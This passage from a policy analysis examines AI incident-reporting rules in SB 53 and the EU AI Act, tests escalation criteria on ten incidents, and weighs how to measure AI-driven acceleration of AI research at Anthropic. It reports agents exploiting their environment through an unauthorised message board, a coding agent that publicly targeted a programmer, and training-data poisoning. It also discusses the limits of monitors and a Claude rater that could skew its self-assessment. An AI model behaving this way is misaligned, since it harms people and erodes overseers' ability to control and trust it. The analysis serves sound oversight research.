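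The office that receives incident reports under SB 53 could in principle act on them, but the law only requires it to review them and allows it to pass them on to other parts of government. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also finds it unclear what consequences a report will have. Article 73 of the EU AI Act is stronger because it requires a national authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, and requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem.

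The first aim of reporting listed in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is to give authorities an early-warning system for finding harmful patterns. Reporting that starts only after harm occurs can still provide early warning if the first harms are small, as they might be with a faulty medical or hiring system.

There is little experience with Article 73 so far. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the expected start date, but the EU has since postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) records that a reporting form has been available since 4 November 2025. A standard form should make reports easier to compare, though outsiders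 can't check this while the reports are confidential.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested how incident criteria work on real cases. They designed a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on rules from health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety. They started with 27 possible considerations and reduced them to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

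1. Was AI a cause?
2. Do existing legal exclusions apply, such as those for military systems?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone extract its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these leads to immediate escalation.
4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor considers them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
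6. Does containing it require cooperation between countries?
7. Did it cause permanent damage with effects in other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The result is "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, and "discard" if neither is necessary. The researchers walked through ten cases, asking what evidence was available at each point and which criterion would have led to a response. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result changed.

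| Case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage | A group linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack organisations in several countries | Escalate |
| Deepfakes | Thousands of people used Grok to make sexualised images of others without consent | Escalate |
| Exposed database | Researchers got about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens from Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
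| Psychological harm | Chatbot users showed signs of serious mental illness, with reports of hospital admissions and deaths | Escalate |
| Hostile agent | A coding agent researched and publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot | Indian authorities disrupted the plot, but AI involvement was unconfirmed | Discard |
| Military targeting | The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
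| School shooting | OpenAI allegedly failed to report a user's violent conversations | Discard |
| Influence campaigns | Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalate |
| Data poisoning | A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

The procedure dealt most easily with cases like the espionage campaign, in which an identifiable group did something serious with a known model. The three discarded cases are more worrying for anyone who wants incidents to trigger a threshold. Discarding the ricin plot makes sense if AI had no part in it, but an assessor who discarded it before the police had examined the suspects' computers could miss the best warning available. The procedure excluded the school shooting case because the model wasn't part of the chain of events that caused the deaths, but the case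 still raises the question of whether a developer acts on dangerous conversations that it detects.

Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with the EU AI Act and SB 53 and identified four reasons why existing rules may miss incidents.

Threshold rules often require confirmed harm, even when the danger is apparent much earlier. A developer may see its model help someone work on a weapon, or discover that its weights have been taken, without learning what happened next. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) recommends working out in advance who can observe each stage of an incident, so that the rule doesn't depend on information that whoever applies it will never have.

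Another problem is that assessing events individually can miss severe cumulative harm, as the deepfakes illustrate. At the peak, people used Grok to make about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. An assessor looking at any one image might rate the harm at level 2 or 3 and see no need for an international response, but Gomez and colleagues estimate that the millions of images together reached level 4 or 5. A rule applied to one image at a time would therefore never require a response.

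Some legal definitions are also hard to apply quickly. To decide whether an AI system has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", a company has to find the relevant obligations, interpret them, and work out what an infringement would look like in its data. SB 53's numerical thresholds are clearer, but an incident can do a lot of harm without reaching them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm. It would fall short of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, unless some of the psychological harm counted as serious injury.

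The remaining reason is that the rules are meant to detect separate events, but some harms are continuous. The researchers therefore propose tolerance monitoring for those harms.

Gomez and colleagues describe the deepfake case inconsistently. They say it passed the severity test, which requires level 4, once they assessed the images together. Elsewhere, they say it reached only level 3 in each of several categories of harm, and that their method has no way to combine categories. If so, the case arguably didn't meet their own severity criterion for escalation, even with the images grouped. This supports their view that existing scales handle psychological harm and loss of dignity badly, but it weakens the claim that their procedure solves the problem.

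The test also doesn't measure what share of incidents the laws miss. The researchers chose ten cases to cover different risks, so the five escalations don't represent a detection rate. They had no independent list of correct answers, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different results. Above all, they applied their own criteria to the cases and compared the laws with those criteria afterwards. The four weaknesses are credible because they are visible in the wording of the laws, but nobody yet knows how often each one causes a regulator to miss an incident.

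### What public databases can count

Until official figures appear, public databases are the main source of incident counts. Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database mostly from news stories, including ones about alleged harm. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find incidents in news articles from around the world. The AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT, classifies entries in the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity. Because the tracker uses the database's entries, a rise in both is only one piece of evidence. The OECD's figures also depend on news coverage.

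News coverage is a poor guide to the events that matter most for thresholds, because a developer's near misses stay unknown until the developer or an employee reveals them. Journalists can report a deepfake of a politician within hours because it is public, but when OpenAI disclosed six cases in September 2026, the earliest was almost a year old. Anyone who had relied on the databases in June would have missed the warnings about OpenAI's agents.

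Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56.4% more than the previous year. AI may have become more dangerous, or people may have used it 56.4% more at the same risk per use. The count could also have risen because journalists became more interested or editors had more time to add cases. A falling count would be just as ambiguous, since a type of incident may stop being news once it becomes common.

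An incident count is more informative if it is divided by a measure of use and covers events that nearly always become known, such as deaths that a court or coroner has linked to an AI system.

Incident databases are better for finding individual cases. A company that reads about a new kind of attack on a competitor can look for the same attack in its own logs, whether or not the database is complete. The EU's Code of Practice has signatories check media and police reports, research papers and incident databases as part of their search for serious incidents. A public entry can lead a company to a case that meets its own trigger.

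### What drug safety suggests about missing reports

Nobody has measured what share of AI incidents goes unreported, but researchers have done so for the side effects of medicines. Drug regulators have long relied on reports from doctors and patients, and other methods, such as reviewing hospital records, can show how many cases those reports missed. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir collected 37 such studies from 12 countries for *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006). The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was somewhat lower, at 85%.

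AI companies might do better than this, because a few developers hold most of the logs and can search them automatically. They might also do worse, because an AI developer is reporting problems with its own product, whereas a doctor who reports a side effect is usually reporting a problem with another organisation's.

The effect of missing reports depends on what the trigger is. If each event has an independent probability q of reaching the record, the chance that at least one of n events does so is

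P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If 94% of events go unreported, the chance q that any one event is reported is 6%. The regulator then has a 95% chance of receiving at least one report if 50 events occur, and a 46% chance if ten occur. A very incomplete record can therefore be good enough when one report triggers an investigation and the harm is fairly common. It is nearly useless for a biological plot that might happen once, because the chance of a report is then only 6%.

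A trigger based on the total number of reports depends on a steady reporting rate, just as a usage metric depends on a stable detector. If 1,000 events occur each year and people report 6% of them, the record will contain 60 reports. If publicity raises the reporting rate to 12%, it will contain 120, even though the number of events hasn't changed. A threshold of 100 reports would then produce a false alarm, and the company might reasonably complain that it was being punished for better reporting.

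Drug regulators reduce this problem by comparing reports with one another. They ask whether a reaction makes up a larger share of reports about one drug than of reports about other drugs. If 20 of 100 reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 50 of 1,000 about the others, the ratio is

(20/100) / (50/1,000) = 4

If doctors had reported only half as many problems of every kind with the first drug, the ratio would be 10/50 divided by 50/1,000, which is still 4. An AI regulator could compare the share of each model's reports that concern a particular harm. The regulator would need hundreds of reports, all using the same categories, and the method would fail if publicity led people to report one kind of harm to one company unusually often. The method could help with chatbots and mental health, but a regulator that receives a handful of critical safety incident reports a year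 couldn't use it.

### Why a company might keep quiet

If a report leads to restrictions, the company that files it pays for doing so. Let C be the cost of the restrictions, F the penalty for failing to report, and p the chance that the regulator discovers the failure. A company that stays silent and gets caught faces both costs, so filing is cheaper only if

C < p × (C + F), or p > C / (C + F)

In California, the penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation, and it applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Suppose the restrictions triggered by a report would cost such a developer $50 million, and that if it were caught not reporting, it would face both the restrictions and the maximum fine. On money alone, it would report only if it thought the chance of getting caught was above 98%. Under the EU AI Act, fines for developers of general-purpose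 models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. That company would report if it thought the chance of getting caught was above about 8%.

The formula leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation, and the wish to do the right thing. OpenAI and Anthropic both published incidents in 2026 that outsiders might never have discovered, so companies clearly don't follow the formula alone. But at the time, no report automatically led to restrictions. If reports had, the companies would have had more to lose by publishing them and might have disclosed less.

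The seven-day rule in Article 73 ensures that a report leads to action, but this may also discourage companies from reporting. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025) warns them that reports often prompt measures by the authorities, possibly including recalls. The Commission tries to reassure developers of general-purpose models that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. This may reduce their legal worries, but they would still bear the cost of any restriction.

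A regulator could encourage reporting by starting with a mild response when a company reports promptly, as the nuclear regulator does. If the restrictions cost a company $5 million after a voluntary report and $50 million after concealment, filing would be cheaper whenever the chance of getting caught exceeded 10%, even with California's small penalty. But a company could then report a serious danger and continue almost as before, so the regulator would still need the power to stop the company if the danger is immediate.

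### Proposed remedies

Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require companies to report near misses, although aviation, banking and industrial safety all use near-miss reports. International aviation rules provide for no-blame investigations of near misses. In the United States, a pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. This gives pilots a reason to report mistakes nobody else would have discovered.

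The same approach would suit AI developers, but "near miss" needs a narrow definition. A large company's monitors may flag thousands of blocked requests and harmless attempts to get around restrictions, and a regulator that received them all could overlook the important ones. The regulator could require a report when all but one of the safeguards against a severe harm have failed. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to ask after the June alert what was still preventing the agents from leaving the network, which is more useful than asking whether anyone had been hurt.

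Employees can report incidents that their company doesn't. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed agents using an unauthorised message board might not qualify. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The Institute for Law & AI notes that outside organisations that test models have no protection from retaliation, although they may be among the first to see a problem. Protecting them would be especially useful when the tester needs the developer's approval to publish, as METR did for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol.

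Another proposal removes much of the company's discretion. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report even one case of certain diseases, including smallpox and SARS. The third criterion in the stress test applies the same idea to stolen model weights, loss of control and help with weapons. Gomez and colleagues would use such a rule where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

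The comparison with smallpox works better for stolen weights than for help with weapons. A laboratory test can confirm smallpox, and investigators can often establish that someone copied a file, but two biologists may disagree about whether a model's answer gave real help or repeated a textbook. A usable rule would have to specify who decides, and could start with a preliminary notification that the company withdraws if experts find the answer harmless. A government that learns of a possible weapons case can also warn other developers or ask the police to investigate without restricting the model, before anyone decides whether it has crossed a threshold.

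For harms that build up, Gomez and colleagues recommend grouping related events, as the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act does for financial companies. Banks must add together computer failures with the same root cause, so several small failures can require a report even if none of them would alone. The criteria for seriousness include whether a failure affected more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasted over 24 hours, reached at least two member states, or cost more than €100,000.

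An AI version would group events that share a technical fault, a model capability or a set of circumstances, within a fixed period. The millions of Grok images would count as one incident. The message board that an OpenAI team noticed in May, the June alert and the attack in July might also count as one, if investigators agreed that all three came from agents learning to exploit their surroundings. That agreement could be hard to reach, because root causes are often unclear until after a serious event, and a company that wanted to avoid a report could describe each case as a different fault.

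A regulator could make this harder by grouping the reports itself and looking for the same fault at other companies. The four items California requires probably wouldn't give it enough information, since a company needn't state the cause, the safeguards that failed or any related events. New York may be able to collect more information without another law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) shows that the state's new office may consider additional reporting requirements, including what companies report after a critical safety incident, so it could ask them for the root cause and for earlier events that shared it.

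## Automated AI research, where usage metrics already stand in for tests

AI can speed up AI research without anything going wrong, so there may be no incident to report. The fear is that models will do so much of the work of building their successors that capabilities improve faster than developers, governments and defenders can respond. The first signs would appear inside the developer, where the users are its own staff. They have little reason to hide what they are doing, and the company can see whether their use of AI is making its models improve faster.

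Karnofsky included automated AI research among his tripwires. In 2024, he estimated that the top research teams had no more than a few hundred people each. A model that could do their work might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands of researchers. New abilities in weapons and hacking could then emerge in quick succession, and a lead of a few months could give one company or country far more capable models than anyone else. Rapid changes in training methods could also make models more likely to develop dangerous goals of their own. He therefore wanted developers to protect model weights against strong espionage programmes, and to have a plan for detecting such goals, before a model reached this point.

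Tests are poorly suited to this threshold. A developer can give a model tasks from its researchers' daily work, but Karnofsky points out that many of the important tasks take months and a lot of computing power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that public benchmarks can't show how much models are speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

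### How much faster, and compared with what

Karnofsky's tripwire is met if AI can do all the work of a top company's main research teams at a similar total cost, or if AI causes, by any mechanism, a dramatic acceleration over the 2022–2024 pace of progress. He chose those years because progress and investment were high and good data exist. Anterola and colleagues compare the wording of the companies' thresholds, which also include an effect on the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises Anthropic's more recent version.

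| Threshold | How much faster | Compared with | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, December 2024 | "Dramatic" acceleration | 2022–2024 | Not stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Five times | 2024 | "Several months" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | Not stated |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice | The fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research | Long enough to make two years' progress in one |

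OpenAI's example of crossing its threshold is an improvement as large as the one from its model o1 to its successor o3, made in about four weeks. Google DeepMind's threshold requires that someone "has" used the model to accelerate development, so a test alone could never show that a model had crossed it.

In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. This takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the work doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. It must also be plausible that the doubling comes largely from AI rather than from more staff or computing power.

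In April, Anthropic's baseline was the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe. The July version uses a past rate of progress instead, which is easier to check but makes the result depend on which past period the company chooses.

### Code, tasks and staff surveys

The simplest usage metric is the share of a company's code that AI writes. Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder reports that each engineer was producing eight times as much code, but that the real productivity gain was unclear.

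One reason is that people still have to check the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and cites Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose writing code takes half of the time needed to develop a model. Making it eight times faster would speed up the whole project by about 1.8 times. Even if coding took no time, the project would only go twice as fast, because the rest of the work would take just as long. A company could therefore report that AI writes all of its code even though it develops models at most twice as fast as before.

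Software development shows a similar gap between activity and output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). With a trigger based on activity, developers could have appeared to be achieving nearly three times as much. Releases are a better measure of what they finished, though counting them doesn't show whether each one was better than before. The result can't be applied directly to AI companies, whose main product is a small number of models and whose researchers may be waiting for experiments to run.

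Anthropic has tried to measure more than code. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the main result in September. The 26 percent figure comes from an index based on a scale by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human involvement). Claude "leads" a task at AL4, where it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises.

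凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic made the index:

1. It sampled work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and compiled about 15,000 tasks in model development.
2. It organised the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, of which 378 were at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed.
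4. A separate Claude model gave each an automation level.

Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

The sample covers a much wider range of work than a count of code does. But the share above a cut-off can rise quickly when many tasks are just below it. Suppose the cut-off for "leading" a task was 80%, and Claude did 78% of the work on every task in February and 82% in August. The index would jump from zero to 100%, although Claude's contribution had barely changed. The index can also stay flat while the pace of research changes, for instance if Claude takes over no new tasks but does its existing ones much better. Anthropic could reduce the first problem by publishing the share of tasks at every level, so that outsiders could see how much work is close to the cut-off.

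Staff surveys address speed more directly. gentic.news reports that in March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that by October, staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported an average gain of about twelvefold. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

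Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October answers very weak evidence. Staff gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Even honest respondents have to imagine how long the same work would have taken without AI, including work they would never have attempted. METR had already warned that calibrated answers to such surveys are difficult to get in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating all of it.

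### How Anthropic met its threshold

The most direct measure is how fast the models improve. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

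There is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above two, if the interval is treated as a rough probability distribution. The figure also depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's overall range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the baseline period.

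METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The choice of baseline is therefore important. Current progress is 1.9 times the old rate, but if AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old rate, and current progress is only about 1.6 times that. The 1.9 figure is close to Anthropic's July threshold, while the 1.6 figure is well short of its April one.

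Anthropic's own estimates rose quickly over the same months, as Mowshowitz traces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Date in 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report: its models have not reached the threshold |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5: an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, and the threshold is not met |
| Before 5 November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5: about 1.7 times |
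| Early November | Anthropic's share prospectus: it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR: 1.9 times |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2: this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Amended prospectus: Anthropic has met the threshold |

Part of the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding unreleased models. METR had data on three, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. An outsider applying Anthropic's rule to public data might therefore have reached a different conclusion.

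Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic agreed four days later, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its statement that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The decision did not rest on what Anthropic had observed from current models, which is the kind of evidence a usage metric would supply. The policy allows this because a doubling counts if the company either observes or expects it.

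The two November documents are consistent, as Zinner says, because one assesses a single model and the other assesses the company's research as a whole. But most threshold policies attach safeguards to particular models. If the company meets the threshold and no existing model does, the policy has to specify which systems need the extra protection. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez writes that Anthropic planned by then to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Both measures apply to the whole company, so they suit this threshold better than a filter on one model's answers would.

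A company that acts when it expects a doubling doesn't have to wait a year to confirm it. But outsiders can check the forecast only afterwards, and a company that wanted to delay acting could forecast slower progress.

### Setting the threshold on the rate of progress

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a rule that depends less on judgment. A company would cross the threshold if its models improved at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. To apply it, an assessor would:

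1. measure progress with a score that goes back several years and still has room to rise, for which they recommend the Epoch Capabilities Index;
2. fit a trend to the company's past scores to get a baseline rate, r₀;
3. compare the newest frontier model with an earlier one from the same company, released at least three months before.

If C is a model's score and t its release date, the recent rate of progress is

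r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old)

and the company has crossed the threshold if r/r₀ is at least 5.

The baseline has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024, or it would rise along with the progress it is meant to measure. If progress became 50% faster every year and the assessor always compared each year's pace with the previous year's, the ratio would stay at 1.5, even though after four years the pace would be about five times the original.

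Anterola and colleagues worked through the rule for Claude Mythos Preview, using scores they read from a chart in its system card. Claude 3 Opus scored 122 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 138 about a year later, which gives a baseline of 16.4 points a year. Mythos scored 161 in April 2026. Opus 4.6 had come out only 61 days earlier, so they compared Mythos with Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days earlier:

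r = (161 − 145) / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

r/r₀ ≈ 43.6 / 16.4 ≈ 2.7

Mythos was therefore well below five. A comparison with Opus 4.6 would have given a ratio of 3.3, but errors in the scores affect the ratio more when the gap is short. If each recent score were off by one point, in opposite directions, the 61-day ratio would change by about 0.7 and the 134-day ratio by about 0.3.

The figure of five comes from OpenAI's threshold. Anterola and colleagues argue that OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds match if "several months" means three. Three months at five times the normal rate produces 15 months of progress, and a year at twice the normal rate produces 24, so both amount to a gain of 12 months.

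The two rules can give very different results, even though the gains are equal. A company that stayed at double the normal rate for five years would gain five extra years of progress without ever reaching a ratio of five. At METR's estimate of 1.9, Anthropic would be far below the proposed threshold, although it has since declared that it met its own threshold. Anterola and colleagues intend their threshold as a minimum that every company could accept, and companies could set stricter limits, but the minimum itself would miss the kind of acceleration that seems to be happening.

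Their calculation suggests setting the limit on the accumulated gain instead. A company would cross it when it got a full year ahead of the old trend, whether that took three months at five times the normal rate or a year at twice the rate. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos, Anthropic gained 16 points when the baseline would have given six, putting it ten points ahead, or about 60% of a normal year's progress. At that pace, it would have reached the limit around the start of July 2026, four months before its announcement. If Mythos was a single jump, the lead would have stopped growing and Anthropic might not have reached the limit at all.

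### How long an acceleration could go unnoticed

Suppose a company releases a frontier model every three months and its progress suddenly becomes five times as fast. If the change happens just after a release, the next model shows the full effect three months later. If it happens a month after a release, the next model reflects one slow month and two fast ones, so measured progress is only 3.7 times the old rate. The company then doesn't cross the threshold until the following release, five months after the acceleration began. The delay can be anywhere from three to almost six months, during which the company makes progress that would have taken between 15 and 30 months at the old rate.

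A doubling is harder to distinguish from chance. At the baseline in the Mythos example, it adds about four points every three months. If models typically score three points above or below the trend, one model four points above it is weak evidence of a doubling. After six months, the difference is about eight points, which would be much harder to explain by chance.

The delay was longer in Anthropic's case. METR dates the faster growth from October 2025, and the system card estimating it at 1.5 times or more came out about 11 months later, in September. Even after a year, METR's interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so it was still unclear whether progress had doubled. Some of this delay may be harmless, since AI probably wasn't the main cause of the faster growth at first.

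The rule is also backward-looking, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. A new model's score reflects research done before the model was available to help. By the time the score shows an acceleration, staff may already be using the model to build the next one. Measuring from the release date adds more delay, and a company could postpone a release to stay below the limit. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model becomes available inside the company, though this might require outside audits.

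The delay matters more if the acceleration compounds. In that case, Cotra's simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in this conclusion. If Cotra's extrapolation is even roughly right, a trigger that takes 11 months to fire fails the lead-time condition. Activity measures could give an earlier warning. A sharp rise in the share of tasks that Claude leads is a good reason to measure progress at once instead of waiting for the next release, even though it doesn't prove that progress has doubled.

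Benchmarks used to measure the pace of progress can also saturate, which is why Anterola and colleagues preferred the composite index to METR's time horizon. The index can continue as long as researchers keep adding harder benchmarks, but they would have to check that each addition doesn't alter the trend. More computing power at the time of use can also raise scores. A break in the trend doesn't show whether AI caused it, so an assessor could look for faster improvement on benchmarks of AI research, or for a sudden change in computing power. Anterola and colleagues add that faster progress may call for more safeguards whatever caused it, because dangerous abilities would arrive sooner.

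### When the company measures itself

Almost all of this evidence comes from the company that would have to respond to it. Anthropic chose the tasks in its index, and its own models rated them. A Claude model could inflate the result by overestimating Claude's contribution, or hide a real increase by understating it. The low February figure is some reassurance, because if the same rater used the same standard then, it couldn't have wrongly put many tasks above the line. But tasks close to the line were probably more common in August, and a rater is most likely to misjudge those.

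Anthropic also relies on automated systems to supervise the agents doing this work. Its real-time monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion agent decisions it analysed from August 2026. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the roughly 50 with the highest priority. As with misuse detectors, these counts don't measure how much the monitors miss.

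METR's assessment was considerably better than a company's unaided report. METR saw scores for unreleased models and published conclusions that Anthropic had not yet reached in public. But it did not have unrestricted access to the models or internal systems, and Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and the kinds of evidence affected, but readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80% estimate.

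Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. This is a serious objection to publishing everything, but a much weaker one to giving several outside reviewers the full evidence in confidence. Their agreement would be informative even if the public never saw the data.

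Anthropic also has incentives to report either slow or fast progress. Meeting the threshold brings burdensome duties, but a company selling shares may benefit from telling investors that its research is accelerating. An outside check therefore has to be able to catch figures that are too high as well as too low.

Anthropic has promised to let third-party evaluators work inside the company. McCandlish uses METR's assessment, which is separate and began earlier, to illustrate why such evaluators are useful. Evaluators with continuing access could record when each model finished training and what it scored, so the company couldn't influence the result by choosing when to release a model. They could also have people rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

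Under the shared procedure that Anterola and colleagues propose, every company would use the same index, baseline and minimum gap between models, so none could choose the combination that suited it best. Anthropic's current index doesn't allow such standardization, because its selection of benchmarks differs from Epoch AI's and its scores aren't comparable with the public ones.
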